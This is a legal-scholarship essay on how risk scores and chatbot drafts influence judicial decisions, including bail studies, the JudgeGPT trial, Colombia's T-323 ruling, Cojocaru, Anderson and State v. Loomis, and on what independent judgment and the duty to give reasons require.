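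In laboratory experiments, people have mostly used algorithmic advice too little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and others in which participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants with a risk score predicted better than those without one but worse than the score alone, so they must have rejected some good advice. The advice also affected predictions about black and white defendants differently when their risk was high. Experiments like these can track individual changes of mind, which a courtroom trial can't, but the participants' predictions don't affect whether anyone goes to jail.

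A judge who goes against a recommendation overrides it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides by 62 bail judges, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results. Some judges did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

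The machine can influence a ruling even when the judge overrides its recommendation, though often it will not have. A judge who distrusts the software may look harder for reasons to do the opposite. A judge may also notice an old conviction on the printout and treat it as decisive, even though it counts for little in the formula.

In *Code is law* (2025), Christoph Engel, Lorenz Linhardt and Marcel Schubert examine COMPAS, the commercial risk score at issue in the Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis*. They argue that its predictions lean towards detention, so a judge who acts on them adopts that leaning, perhaps without knowing it. An analysis of the predictions cannot show how often judges act on them.

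Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is a fair reading of the averages, and it counts against the idea that judges generally accept scores without question. They acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools, almost all in the United States. A larger problem is that most of these studies measure net changes, while automation bias occurs in individual decisions. Judges could accept bad recommendations in some cases and resist good ones in others, and the average effect would still be modest.

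### How many decisions could have changed

A tool can change many decisions with little effect on the average if it moves some toward its recommendations and others away from them. Suppose a tool recommends an outcome in each of 100 cases. Judges would have reached the recommended outcome in 66 cases without the tool, and they reach it in 70 with the tool. Agreement is 70% and the net change is four percentage points, but the tool could have changed anywhere from 4% to 64% of the decisions.

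| What the judge would order | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended outcome with or without the tool | 66 | 36 |
| Recommended outcome only with the tool | 4 | 34 |
| Recommended outcome only without the tool | 0 | 30 |
| Another outcome with or without the tool | 30 | 0 |
| **Decisions the tool changed** | **4** | **64** |

Agreement rose from 66 cases to 70, so at least four decisions must have switched. In the minimum case, four judges change their decisions because of the tool and the others decide as before.

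The tool could have changed at most 64 decisions. Without it, the judges would have gone against its recommendation in 34 cases, so at most 34 decisions can have switched to the recommendation. The judges went against the recommendation in 30 cases when they had the tool, so at most 30 can have switched away from it. If all 64 switched, the judges would still agree with the tool in exactly 70 cases.

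A defendant will be more interested in a single decision. Suppose the judge ordered what the tool recommended, and the defendant wants to know the chance that the tool changed the outcome. There are 70 such decisions. At least 4 of them (about 6%) must be switches, since no more than 66 could have come out that way without the tool. At most 34 (about 49%) can be switches. So even someone with perfect statistics about this court could say only that the chance is between 6% and 49%.

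The high figures are implausible because they require every judge who disagreed with the tool to switch to its recommendation, and nearly half of those who agreed with it to switch away. If seeing a recommendation never turns a judge against it, exactly four decisions changed, or 6% of those that matched the tool's recommendation. That assumption may be roughly true of many courts, but group totals cannot confirm it, and the studies of overrides give some reason to doubt it.

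Leaving aside sampling error, the same arithmetic shows that the PSA changed between 6% and 55% of orders in Dane County. For an order that matched the recommendation, the chance that the PSA changed it was between 7% and 40%.

When the formula recommended a signature bond, judges who had not seen the printout ordered one 85% of the time. That left few decisions for the PSA to change, so for a person who received the recommended signature bond, the chance that the PSA made the difference was only 4% to 17%. When the formula recommended cash bail, judges without the printout ordered a signature bond 57% of the time. Judges with the printout ordered cash bail 52% of the time, and in principle all of those cases could have ended in a signature bond without it. For a person who received the recommended cash bail, the chance that the PSA made the difference was therefore between 16% and 100%.

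So people who got the lenient outcome can take fairly good reassurance from the trial, but those who got the harsh one, who are much more likely to complain, learn hardly anything from it.

Evidence about the particular case can narrow the range. For instance, the judge might have noted a provisional view before opening the score. Richeri's oral verdict in Esquel is evidence of this kind. A provisional view is far better evidence about one case than any average, though it is not quite the same as the decision the judge would have made without a score, because a judge who knows a score is coming may think less hard before seeing it.

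### When judge and machine would have agreed anyway

Lawyers commonly test causation by asking whether the result would have happened without the factor in question. Under this "but-for" test, the tool did not cause a decision if the judge would have ordered the same thing without it. In the invented court, that is true of between 36 and 66 of the 70 matching decisions.

The but-for test usually gives a sensible answer. If a score repeats what a judge has already concluded, it would be odd to call the score the cause of the order. But the test gives a strange answer when the judge's own view and the score were each enough to produce the order. Suppose a judge reads the file and thinks it justifies detention, then sees a "high risk" label that would have led the judge to order detention even if the file had left the matter in doubt. The judge would have detained the defendant without the label,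 and would also have done so with the label and a doubtful file. So neither the judge's own view nor the label passes the but-for test, although the detention clearly had a cause.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to grade such cases. They count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on the factor in question. If that number is *k*, the factor's degree of responsibility is

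1 / (*k* + 1).

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because the result would change if any one of them switched. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

In the detention case, the label becomes decisive only if the judge's own view of the file changes. Because that is one change, the label has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and so does the judge's view. If a prosecutor's request would also have been enough by itself, each of the three would have a degree of 1/3.

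These numbers are not shares of the decision, which would add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, the six voters in the majority each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6. So a degree of 1/2 for the label does not mean that the machine made half the decision. "Responsibility" here means only a contribution to the result, and does not settle who is legally or morally accountable for it.

The bigger limitation is that the calculation requires knowing how the judge combined the file with the label. If either was enough for detention, the label has a degree of 1/2. If the judge required both to point toward detention, the label has a degree of 1, because the outcome depended on it. If the judge read the label but gave it no weight, the degree is 0. A court that writes only that it "considered" the score could have used it in any of these ways.

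In the invented court, the tool's average degree of responsibility could be anywhere from about 0.06 to about 0.74. It would be 0.06 if the tool changed 4 of the 70 matching decisions and the judges ignored it in the other 66, and 0.74 if it changed 34 and was one of two sufficient grounds in the other 36. Chockler and Halpern's measure helps pin down what people disagree about when they argue over whether a score "played a role", but it cannot supply the missing evidence about what the judge would have done.

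A judge might also see "high risk", stop reading and order detention, when reading the whole file would have led to the same order. Under the but-for test, the label again made no difference. Chockler and Halpern would call the label a cause, but not the judge's own assessment, because it never took place. Many people would find this much more troubling than if the judge had finished reading, even though the defendant spends the same time in jail.

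### From scores to drafts

Agreement between a machine's output and a ruling is weak evidence that the machine influenced the judge, and it is weaker for chatbots than for risk scores. A risk score comes from a formula that works the same way for every judge, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the judge types. A judge who asks "is this objection sound?" may not have decided yet, but one who writes "draft reasons for rejecting this objection" has already chosen the outcome, and the draft will almost always agree with the ruling without having influenced it.

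Unlike a number, a draft can also change the reasons for a ruling. The reasons are easier to change than the outcome because there are usually several ways to justify the same order. If a summary leaves out a witness, the judge may never discuss her in the ruling. A draft may also base the result on a procedural point when the judge would have relied on the facts. The losing party then has a different argument to answer, even though the order is the same.

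Drafts may affect outcomes too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments with invented cases in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring (the first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it) and framing (people respond differently to the same facts depending on how they are described). A draft that proposes 30 months in prison gives the judge both a number and a description of the facts. But risk scores can also act as anchors, and their measured effects have been modest, so drafts may not have large effects either.

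How much a machine's draft could change rulings depends partly on how often the machine would decide differently from the judge. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave a GPT model a legal problem that other researchers had earlier given to professional judges. The model reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. If those judges had adopted the model's answer, 48% of their decisions would have changed from legally incorrect to correct. In the Dane County bail cases, however, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a large language model would have made decisions less accurate. Both studies compared judges and models working separately. They show how much a model's draft could influence rulings, but judges who read one might be influenced very little.

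Experiments on AI help with legal work have mostly used law students and measured quality or speed. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 students legal complaints to assess, some with a one-sentence AI summary. The summaries made no difference to any measure of performance, whereas AI highlighting of the text made the students about 30% faster with no loss of quality. The students still had the full complaint in front of them, so the study is weak evidence about a judge who reads a summary in place of a long file.

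Other student experiments suggest that AI can improve the reasoning in a document. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that o1-preview, a reasoning model, added analytical depth to students' work. In a randomised trial of about 100 students at the University of Minnesota, those who used AI in the early stages understood the legal principles no worse afterwards than the others did, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. If judges respond similarly, AI could improve the reasons in many rulings without changing who wins. But students writing a memo don't have to choose a winner, so these trials could not have detected a change in outcomes.

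The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built a text generator called JudgeGPT that searches Pakistani rulings and statutes before it answers. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive the tool with training in how to use it, the tool with a general course on technology and law, or the general course alone.

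Districts with more judges in the fully trained group resolved more cases. In a district with a typical share of these judges, the gain was 6.3%, or about 1,850 cases a year. The rate of appeals did not rise. A language model compared each judge's opinions from before and after the training, without being told which was which. It rated the later one better 59% of the time for judges with the tool and full training and 42% of the time for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who made some of the same comparisons agreed with the model in about 71% of them.

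None of this shows whether litigants who would have lost now win. The appeal rate could stay steady even if many outcomes changed, because the new losers could appeal instead. The available records also covered only appeals within the same trial courts, since higher courts may take years to reverse or uphold enough of the decisions to compare.

The chat logs are better evidence of where the tool could have influenced a ruling. Nearly 60% of the judges' prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted the tool to write, edit or format the text. In those cases the tool could shape the reasons but was unlikely to change the outcome. In another fifth, judges asked it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input of their own. The share of rulings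 affected may differ, since one case can produce dozens of prompts and a judge may reject the answer. A simple question about the law can also decide a case if the answer is wrong and the judge believes it.

Mehmood and colleagues' random assignment would allow a more direct test. With records of individual cases, researchers could compare how often claimants win, or how long sentences are, between judges with and without the tool. That would still measure only the net change, with the same uncertainty as in the invented court. A more revealing experiment would give judges the same hypothetical case with an AI draft randomly chosen to favour one side or the other. If the draft's direction had no influence, both groups would rule for the claimant equally often. Any gap between them would be the minimum share of judges whose decision depended on which draft they received.

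## Whether the judge exercised independent judgment

A judge can decide a case differently because of a machine's draft and still decide it independently. Lawyers write briefs to change what judges would otherwise do, and when a brief succeeds, nobody concludes that the lawyer decided the case. Whether the judgment was independent depends on how the judge came to agree. Judges exercise independent judgment when they read the brief, go back to the evidence, consider the other side's answer and find the brief convincing, rather than agreeing because it reads well and they are tired or rushed.

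Independent judgment in this sense differs from judicial independence, which means that governments and litigants cannot pressure judges or punish them for their decisions. A judge free from such pressure might still sign a draft without thinking.

Neither who wrote a ruling nor whether the machine changed the outcome is a good guide to whether the judge exercised independent judgment. A judge may write every word of a ruling but take its conclusion from a chatbot. A judge who signs a draft without reading it has not judged the case, even if the draft orders what the judge would have ordered anyway.

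A good test would be to ask the judge, without the draft at hand, why the losing side's best argument fails. Courts do not question judges this way, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. They also have to assess the outcome and the reasons separately, because a judge can think hard about who should win without considering the argument the ruling gives for it.

Some scholars want more from a judge than this. Nathalie Smuha draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea of "poetic justice" to argue that good judging takes certain human virtues as well as knowledge of the law, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). Smuha is describing an ideal, and a judge with little imagination or sympathy can still meet the minimum the law sets.

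### The rule against delegation

Legal systems give the power to decide a case to particular officeholders, who must use it themselves. A judge who falls ill cannot ask a friend to hear the case, however able the friend is, because only the judge was appointed to do so.

Litigants have a matching right to their lawful judge, which Spanish-speaking lawyers call the *juez natural*. The law must specify in advance which court hears which kind of case, so that a government cannot pick a compliant judge or set up a special tribunal once it knows who the defendant is. If a program makes the decision and the judge only signs it, the lawful judge has not decided the case.

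Colombia's constitutional court applied both ideas to AI in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. It held that judges may not use AI to replace their own reasoning when they interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give reasons or reach the decision. They may use it for administration, handling documents, and correcting and summarising text. The court also held that only the lawful judge can decide which evidence to admit, the subject of point IV in the Esquel ruling. *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* (Losano, 2026) likewise discusses the Colombian judgment in terms of the right to a lawful judge.

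The rule is clear when a judge hands the whole case to a machine, which few judges would admit to doing, but less clear when the machine helps with part of the work. The Colombian court lists summarising as a permitted use and weighing evidence as a forbidden one, but summarising testimony involves some weighing of it.

### Text borrowed from the parties

Courts had to decide how much borrowed text a ruling can contain long before judges had chatbots. A striking example is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013). A pregnant woman's uterus ruptured while she was a hospital patient, and her unborn son suffered permanent brain damage. The family sued the hospital, a nurse and three doctors. The trial judge found all five liable and awarded about 4 million Canadian dollars. His reasons had 368 paragraphs, and 321 of them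 (87%) reproduced the family's written closing argument without acknowledgment.

The province's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, with one judge dissenting, because it was not satisfied that the trial judge had considered the law and the evidence independently. The Supreme Court disagreed. It presumed that judges do their work honestly and impartially. To rebut that presumption, the losing side must show that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge did not consider the evidence and the issues and decide them independently. The court discouraged extensive copying and failure to credit sources, but held that neither is enough by itself to overturn a ruling.

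The court found evidence that the trial judge had thought for himself in the parts of his ruling that he had not copied. He had rejected some of the family's submissions, stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the amount of damages. Independent judgment is a requirement of fair procedure, and a judge can satisfy it and still make serious mistakes. The court found that this judge had often been wrong, and it dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. In the nurse's case, for example, the evidence showed that the staff could not have delivered the boy in time to prevent the damage, however quickly the nurse had reacted.

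In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the winning side wrote its draft at the judge's request. Anderson, a 39-year-old teacher, was the only woman among eight applicants for recreation director of a North Carolina city. The four men on the selection committee voted for a 24-year-old man, and the one woman voted for Anderson, who sued for sex discrimination.

After a two-day trial, the judge found for Anderson in a short memorandum, explained why, and asked her lawyer to draft more detailed findings along the same lines. The city objected to the draft at length, and the lawyer replied. The judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft in organisation and content. A federal appeals court thought this way of preparing a ruling justified especially close review, and it reversed the judge's decision.

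The Supreme Court restored the ruling. It acknowledged that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate when they draft the findings, and it had criticised judges for adopting such drafts word for word. But it said that even findings adopted word for word are legally the court's own, and that appeal judges should review them as they would any others. In Anderson's case it saw no reason to doubt that the findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions".

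That last remark, about Anderson's case, describes what the judge actually did. The rule before it is about legal status and would apply even to a judge who had adopted the draft without thinking. The two are easy to confuse when a court says that a ruling is "the judge's", but only the remark is about independent judgment. It rested on good evidence, because the judge had recorded a conclusion and the main reasons before seeing the draft, had let the other side attack the draft, and had then changed it.

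In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) argues that a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail the *Cojocaru* test. That seems right if the losing side can prove that a program supplied the reasoning and the judge merely accepted it, but it is too strong as a prediction about AI-assisted judgments in general. A judge who took 87% of his paragraphs from one side's lawyers passed the test, so proof that a chatbot composed much of a judgment is unlikely to be enough. Lee also points out that litigants usually cannot know how a judge produced the reasons, and without that evidence the presumption protects the judge.

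### Clerks, lawyers and chatbots as drafters

Judges who use text generators often compare them to law clerks. The comparison works for authorship, since a judge who signs a clerk's draft did not write the words either. Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* is mainly about academic writing. It responds to the law professor Daniel Solove, who had asked how a scholar who directs an AI differs from a judge who directs a clerk. It argues that opinions are exercises of government power and that one judge's signature on them is only a convention, whereas a scholar's name on an article tells readers who wrote it. If anything, this argument helps judges who use AI, because it implies that readers of opinions were never promised that the judge wrote them personally.

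The comparison between a chatbot and a law clerk is weaker for independent judgment, because a judge's trust in a clerk's draft rests partly on facts about the clerk. A judge can ask the clerk why the draft leaves out a witness. Whether she says she found him unconvincing or forgot him, the judge learns something about how she wrote the draft. A chatbot will also answer, usually fluently, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how it produced the draft. The judge therefore can't rely on that answer to explain the omission, but can still ask whether the witness matters and check the reply against the file.

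Clerks and lawyers also owe duties to the court. A clerk who invents a precedent may lose the job, and a lawyer who does so risks sanctions. No judge can check everything, so judges depend on other people having reasons to be careful. Nobody can discipline a chatbot, so trust in it has to come from testing. A court can run a program on a thousand old cases and count its mistakes, which would be impractical with a clerk. But a score from this testing describes the program's usual performance, and the judge still has to find out whether the current draft contains mistakes.

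A lawyer's draft has a further safeguard that a chatbot's lacks. Everybody knows which side the lawyer is on, and the opponent can object, as the city did in detail in *Anderson*. When a judge privately asks a chatbot for reasons, neither side sees the draft. Judges could restore most of this safeguard by sending the draft to both parties before signing it, though this would cause some delay.

Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. The Corte Constitucional tested ChatGPT and found that its answers depended on the context supplied, including whether the person asking was described as a judge or a student. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025) introduces an article by three legal scholars who argue against using language models in judging, partly because the models give "brittle and arbitrary" results in experiments on interpreting legal texts.

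People vary too, as the Texas bail magistrates did. *Silicon Formalism* suggests that a model can be consistent when the law is clear. The problem is greatest on close questions, and a judge who asks the model only once may not notice that the question was close.

Suppose a chatbot favours the tenant in 70% of its answers to some question and the landlord in 30%, and that each answer is independent of the last. A judge who asks once and adopts the answer has let chance decide. A judge who already favours the landlord can keep asking until the program agrees. The probability of getting at least one answer for the landlord in five attempts is

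1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

That judge chose the outcome personally but went looking for reasons to support it. Asking the question several times, from each side's point of view, could also be useful, because disagreement among the answers would be a sign that the case needs a closer look.

### Which came first, the decision or the chatbot

Courts cannot observe a judge's thinking, so they look for evidence that the judge reached a conclusion before consulting the machine. The Colombian judgment relied heavily on such evidence.

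The case concerned charges for an autistic boy's therapy. His mother, whom the court called Blanca to protect her privacy, lived in extreme poverty. She sued the health insurer by *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. A municipal judge ruled for her in December 2022, and a circuit judge upheld the decision on 30 January 2023.

In his ruling, the circuit judge stated his position, set out the relevant constitutional provisions and discussed an earlier case with very similar facts. He found that the charges were a barrier to the boy's care. He announced only after this that he would use AI to extend the arguments for the decision he had adopted. He printed four questions with ChatGPT's answers. He had asked whether an autistic child is exempt from such charges, whether courts should grant claims of this kind, whether the charges are a barrier to care, and whether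 the constitutional court had ruled favourably in similar cases. He wrote that he used AI to save drafting time and that he had checked the information.

The constitutional court took a sworn statement from the judge. He said that he had decided the case by traditional means and had used the free version of ChatGPT as a working tool, much as one might look up a document in a library catalogue. On 2 August 2024 the court accepted this, held that his decision was valid, and called it untenable to say that ChatGPT had replaced him.

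The court was less happy with how he had used ChatGPT. He had disclosed the questions and answers, but had not properly explained the tool or how context affects its answers. In two of his questions, he had practically asked it how to resolve the case, and the court said that such questions are not admissible. In one answer, ChatGPT had attributed the exemption from charges to a 2015 law that did not contain it, and the judge had printed this despite saying that he had checked.

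The court was probably right that the circuit judge decided before he consulted ChatGPT, but its evidence was weaker than its language suggested. It pointed to the order of the sections in his ruling, but a judge who had asked ChatGPT on the first morning could have produced the same document. The sworn statement came from the judge himself, who had the most to lose. It is also a little odd to ask whether a court should grant a claim after deciding to grant it, although a judge who wanted extra support might well do so. The best evidence was that he hardly needed ChatGPT to find the answer, since the municipal judge had already ruled for the mother without it and the constitutional court had decided a very similar case the same way.

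The order in which a judge consulted a chatbot and reached a decision is good evidence about the chatbot's influence on the decision, but even firm proof of that order bears only indirectly on independent judgment. Judges read the parties' briefs before deciding, and nobody thinks this makes them less independent. A judge who consults a chatbot first can still examine its answer and reject it.

The appeals court in *Anderson* had repeatedly condemned judges who announced a winner and then left the winner to write the findings, though much the same sequence saved the Colombian ruling. Both courts had a point, because an early decision shows that the judge chose the outcome, but the later text may contain findings the judge never made. The U.S. Supreme Court was reassured in *Anderson* because the judge's first memorandum had already stated the essential findings. A dated note of the outcome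 and the main reasons is therefore much better evidence of independent judgment than a bare verdict.

A judge who has someone else write the reasons may also lose a chance to change their mind, because trying to write out an argument sometimes shows that it does not work. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that AI will make opinions easier to produce and more plentiful but often less deliberative. A chatbot can write a smooth argument for a bad conclusion, so the judge may never run into the difficulty that would have made them reconsider. Clerks' drafts carry the same risk, although a clerk who gets stuck can tell the judge.

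### The footnote about Judge Rodriguez

In February 2026 a US appeals court raised the question of order but lacked the evidence to answer it. The court was reviewing a decision on Texas election law by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in San Antonio, in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. In the opinion's first footnote, Judge Edith Jones wrote that Rodriguez had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI as an adjunct to his work on a Texas election case, though she conceded that it was uncertain whether this was the same case. She added that the public must not come to believe that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", and quoted a warning that Legal Tech Monitor attributes to Senator Chuck Grassley.

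In *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, Zeller replied that the newspaper article did not support the insinuation, because Rodriguez had run his experiment after finishing the opinion. Zeller is not a neutral observer, since he is general counsel of JetStream, an AI security company, but he reproduces the *Journal*'s passage. According to the passage, Rodriguez and his clerks went through hundreds of thousands of exhibits and the testimony of more than 70 witnesses, and after ten months he issued a 140-page opinion. Then, out of curiosity, he gave the same evidence to an AI tool, and within minutes it drafted findings of fact that had taken his team weeks.

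Although the passage doesn't date the experiment and is a reporter's account, not the judge's own record, it favours Zeller's reading. The comparison with the team's weeks of work makes sense only if the team had already written its findings. If so, the program could not have influenced them. A judge who decides a case before comparing the result with a machine's draft has kept the two contributions about as separate as they can be.

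This defence covers only the experiment. The *Journal* also reported that Rodriguez has used AI ever since to summarise filings, work out the facts and prepare questions for hearings. The article says he still makes every final decision himself. That may well be true, but the order of events cannot show it in those later cases, because he uses AI before he decides. Jones's worry about public perception also still applies, although a footnote that links a judge to AI on an uncertain basis seems likely to make that perception worse.

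### Whether the final word is enough

Most rules on judicial AI, and most of its defenders, rely on the judge having the final word. Some legal scholars doubt that this makes assistance safer than handing the task to a machine. They argue that people are bad at supervising a system that is usually right, because their attention drifts and their own skills fade with disuse. Errors are especially hard to spot in work the supervisor could not easily do unaided, which is often the work people most want help with. The judge then approves the machine's output without really checking it, and the machine ends up deciding without anyone's authorisation.

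This would explain why assistance might be as bad as delegation. The critics argue that it is worse because officials may approve a less reliable tool to assist a judge than to decide cases alone, expecting the judge to catch its mistakes. Suppose officials would let a program decide small claims alone only if it got no more than 2% of them wrong, but would accept a drafting assistant that got 10% wrong. The judge would have to catch four out of five of the assistant's mistakes to match the program working alone.

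Whether judges catch that many is unknown. Much of the evidence for fading attention comes from fields such as aviation and driving, and the bail studies found little sign that judges generally defer to risk scores. A judge who reads a persuasive draft may be more likely to defer than one who sees a number, but that needs testing. In the meantime, the critics' advice is sensible. They would give the machine whole tasks that need no judge, such as transcribing hearings, and be wary of tasks such as drafting reasons, where nobody can separate the judge's contribution from the machine's.

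Defenders of AI point to the problems courts already have. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026) presents AI drafting as help for judges, and regards overworked courts and falling public confidence as the real concern. A commentary in The National Law Review argues that the judges who got into trouble had used the wrong kind of AI, and that better legal tools would leave people more time to examine testimony and weigh what is fair. This is a serious argument because a judge with 20 minutes per case may not be exercising much independent judgment now. But it works only if judges spend the saved time on the hard parts of their cases. If the court gives them more cases instead, they could have less time to think about each one.

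In *Against AI-shaming*, the law professor Lessig (2026) defends people who use AI to write, although he does not use it that way himself. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026) in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he says everyone knows that important people constantly have others write for them, and he asks why ordinary people should not have the same privilege. If society is going to shame them for using AI, he says, it should also shame the powerful for using staff. On 4 December 2026, Lessig took up the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026), subtitled "Welcome Judges!".

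Lessig's staff argument was about ordinary writers, but it applies easily to courts. Judges are among the important people whose staff write for them, so anyone who accepts clerks' drafts needs a reason beyond authorship to object to a chatbot's. The critics have one, which is that the judge may stop thinking. To be consistent, they would also have to ask whether judges who sign their clerks' work have stopped thinking, and perhaps courts should have asked that more often.

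### Four rulings in the same case

Suppose a tenant sues for the return of an $1,800 deposit. The landlord kept it because of a scratched floor and has photographs of the scratches, but they are undated. Four judges each hear the case, use a chatbot and order the landlord to return the money.

| Judge | Decided first? | Checked the output? | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Noted after the hearing that undated photographs did not prove the tenant's fault, had the chatbot draft reasons on that basis, compared them with the file and removed an invented detail |
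| Brown | Yes | No | Made the same note, asked only for "reasons why the tenant wins" and signed the draft unread; it relied on a missed legal deadline that neither side had mentioned |
| Cole | No | Yes | Asked the chatbot who should win, then studied the lease and photographs, worked through the landlord's best argument and concluded that it failed |
| Drew | No | No | Asked the chatbot who should win and rewrote its answer in Drew's own style without opening the file |

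Adams exercised independent judgment on both the outcome and the reasons, although the chatbot wrote most of the ruling. Brown did so only on the outcome. The landlord now has to appeal against a deadline argument that Brown never considered, and the ruling doesn't include Brown's real view of the photographs.

Cole also exercised independent judgment, because Cole checked the substance of the dispute. Confirming only that the cited laws existed would not have been enough. Cole might have ruled for the landlord without the chatbot's suggestion, and perhaps even Cole could not say whether that would have happened. But a judge who had read a good brief from the tenant might be just as unsure how they would have ruled without it.

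Drew exercised no independent judgment, despite writing every word and reaching a defensible result. Under the *Cojocaru* test, the landlord would have the best chance challenging Brown's ruling, which contains a deadline that nobody argued about. Drew's ruling deals with the photographs, reads like Drew's other work and has no obvious flaw, so the presumption that judges do their work would probably protect it.

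## What the reasons must say about the machine

Drew's ruling on the tenant's deposit explains clearly why undated photographs prove nothing, but it doesn't mention that a chatbot supplied the explanation. Most courts wouldn't consider this an omission. Judges have to give reasons for their orders, but the law rarely specifies whether those reasons must mention a machine that helped with the order or the reasons.

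### The duty to give reasons

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. It does not mention reasons, but *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) lists a reasoned judgment among the article's implied guarantees.

The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, has set a fairly low minimum. A judge must answer the arguments that could decide the case, but not every argument the parties raise. How much the judge must write depends on the kind of decision and on the country's legal traditions. An appeal court can sometimes simply endorse the lower court's reasons, and a judge can reject some arguments by implication. If a judgment does not explain a conviction, the European Court may even presume that a defendant who attended every hearing knows the reasons. But a judgment that ignores evidence crucial to guilt or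 innocence can breach the duty to give reasons.

Under a formal duty to give reasons, the reviewing court checks that the ruling contains reasons on the points that matter, but not whether they are correct. A substantive duty also requires the reasons to be detailed and sound enough to support the order. Brazil and Mexico have a substantive duty, and one result has been frequent appeals by people who merely disagree with the reasoning.

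Text generators make the formal duty much easier to meet, because a judge can paste in the parties' arguments and get a fluent answer to each. Point IV of the Esquel ruling did respond to both of the defence's objections. A bad argument from a chatbot would not meet a substantive duty, but only because the argument was bad. If the chatbot's argument was good, the judge would satisfy either duty by using it, without having to say where it came from.

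### Stated reasons and actual ones

A judge's stated reasons may leave out what actually influenced the decision, such as sympathy for a witness or a number on a printout. Legal scholars disagree about how candid judges must be with the public about this. Some hold that judges must reveal their real motives, while others hold that they need only give reasons they sincerely believe justify the outcome, even if other considerations led them to it.

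The main argument for the stricter view is that a losing party can challenge only the reasons it can see. Suppose a judge detains a man because of his risk score but writes only about his missed court dates. The man's lawyer may refute the point about the dates without ever challenging the score that led to his detention.

Supporters of the looser view can reply that people often misunderstand their own motives, so judges may be unable to be fully candid. Judges who sit together may also agree on an outcome for different private reasons. And a legal argument can guide later courts even if it did not first persuade the judge. The English judge Lord Mansfield reputedly went further and advised against giving reasons at all, because the decision would probably be right but the reasons would certainly be wrong.

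If Drew sincerely believes that undated photographs prove nothing, the deposit ruling passes the looser test. It still fails the stricter one, because Drew ruled for the tenant on the chatbot's advice. Brown's ruling fails both, because Brown had not read the argument and so could not sincerely believe it. Chubut's highest court was closer to the looser view when it held that judges need not account for the materials they consult.

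A duty to mention the machine can be much narrower than a duty to reveal motives. A judge needs no self-knowledge to report opening a risk score or asking a chatbot for a draft. Saying what difference the score or draft made is harder, and the best-known ruling on risk scores relied heavily on a judge's attempt to do so.

### The score in *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them when choosing the sentence.

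Before sentencing, Judge Scott Horne received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: pretrial misconduct, any reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison.

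The prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including under supervision, and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half years.

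Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a court using COMPAS doesn't know how the program compares a defendant with other people, or even which state those people come from. Horne refused. He said he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The vote was 7–0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

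Loomis had argued that he could not check the accuracy of the scores, because Northpointe treats the program as a trade secret and does not reveal how it weighs the facts. The court replied that he could check the facts themselves. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including how often he had been arrested (12 times), and he was free to argue that the resulting scores were wrong. This answers only part of his objection, because a defendant with the list can spot an arrest that never happened but can't find out whether the program gives arrests too much weight.

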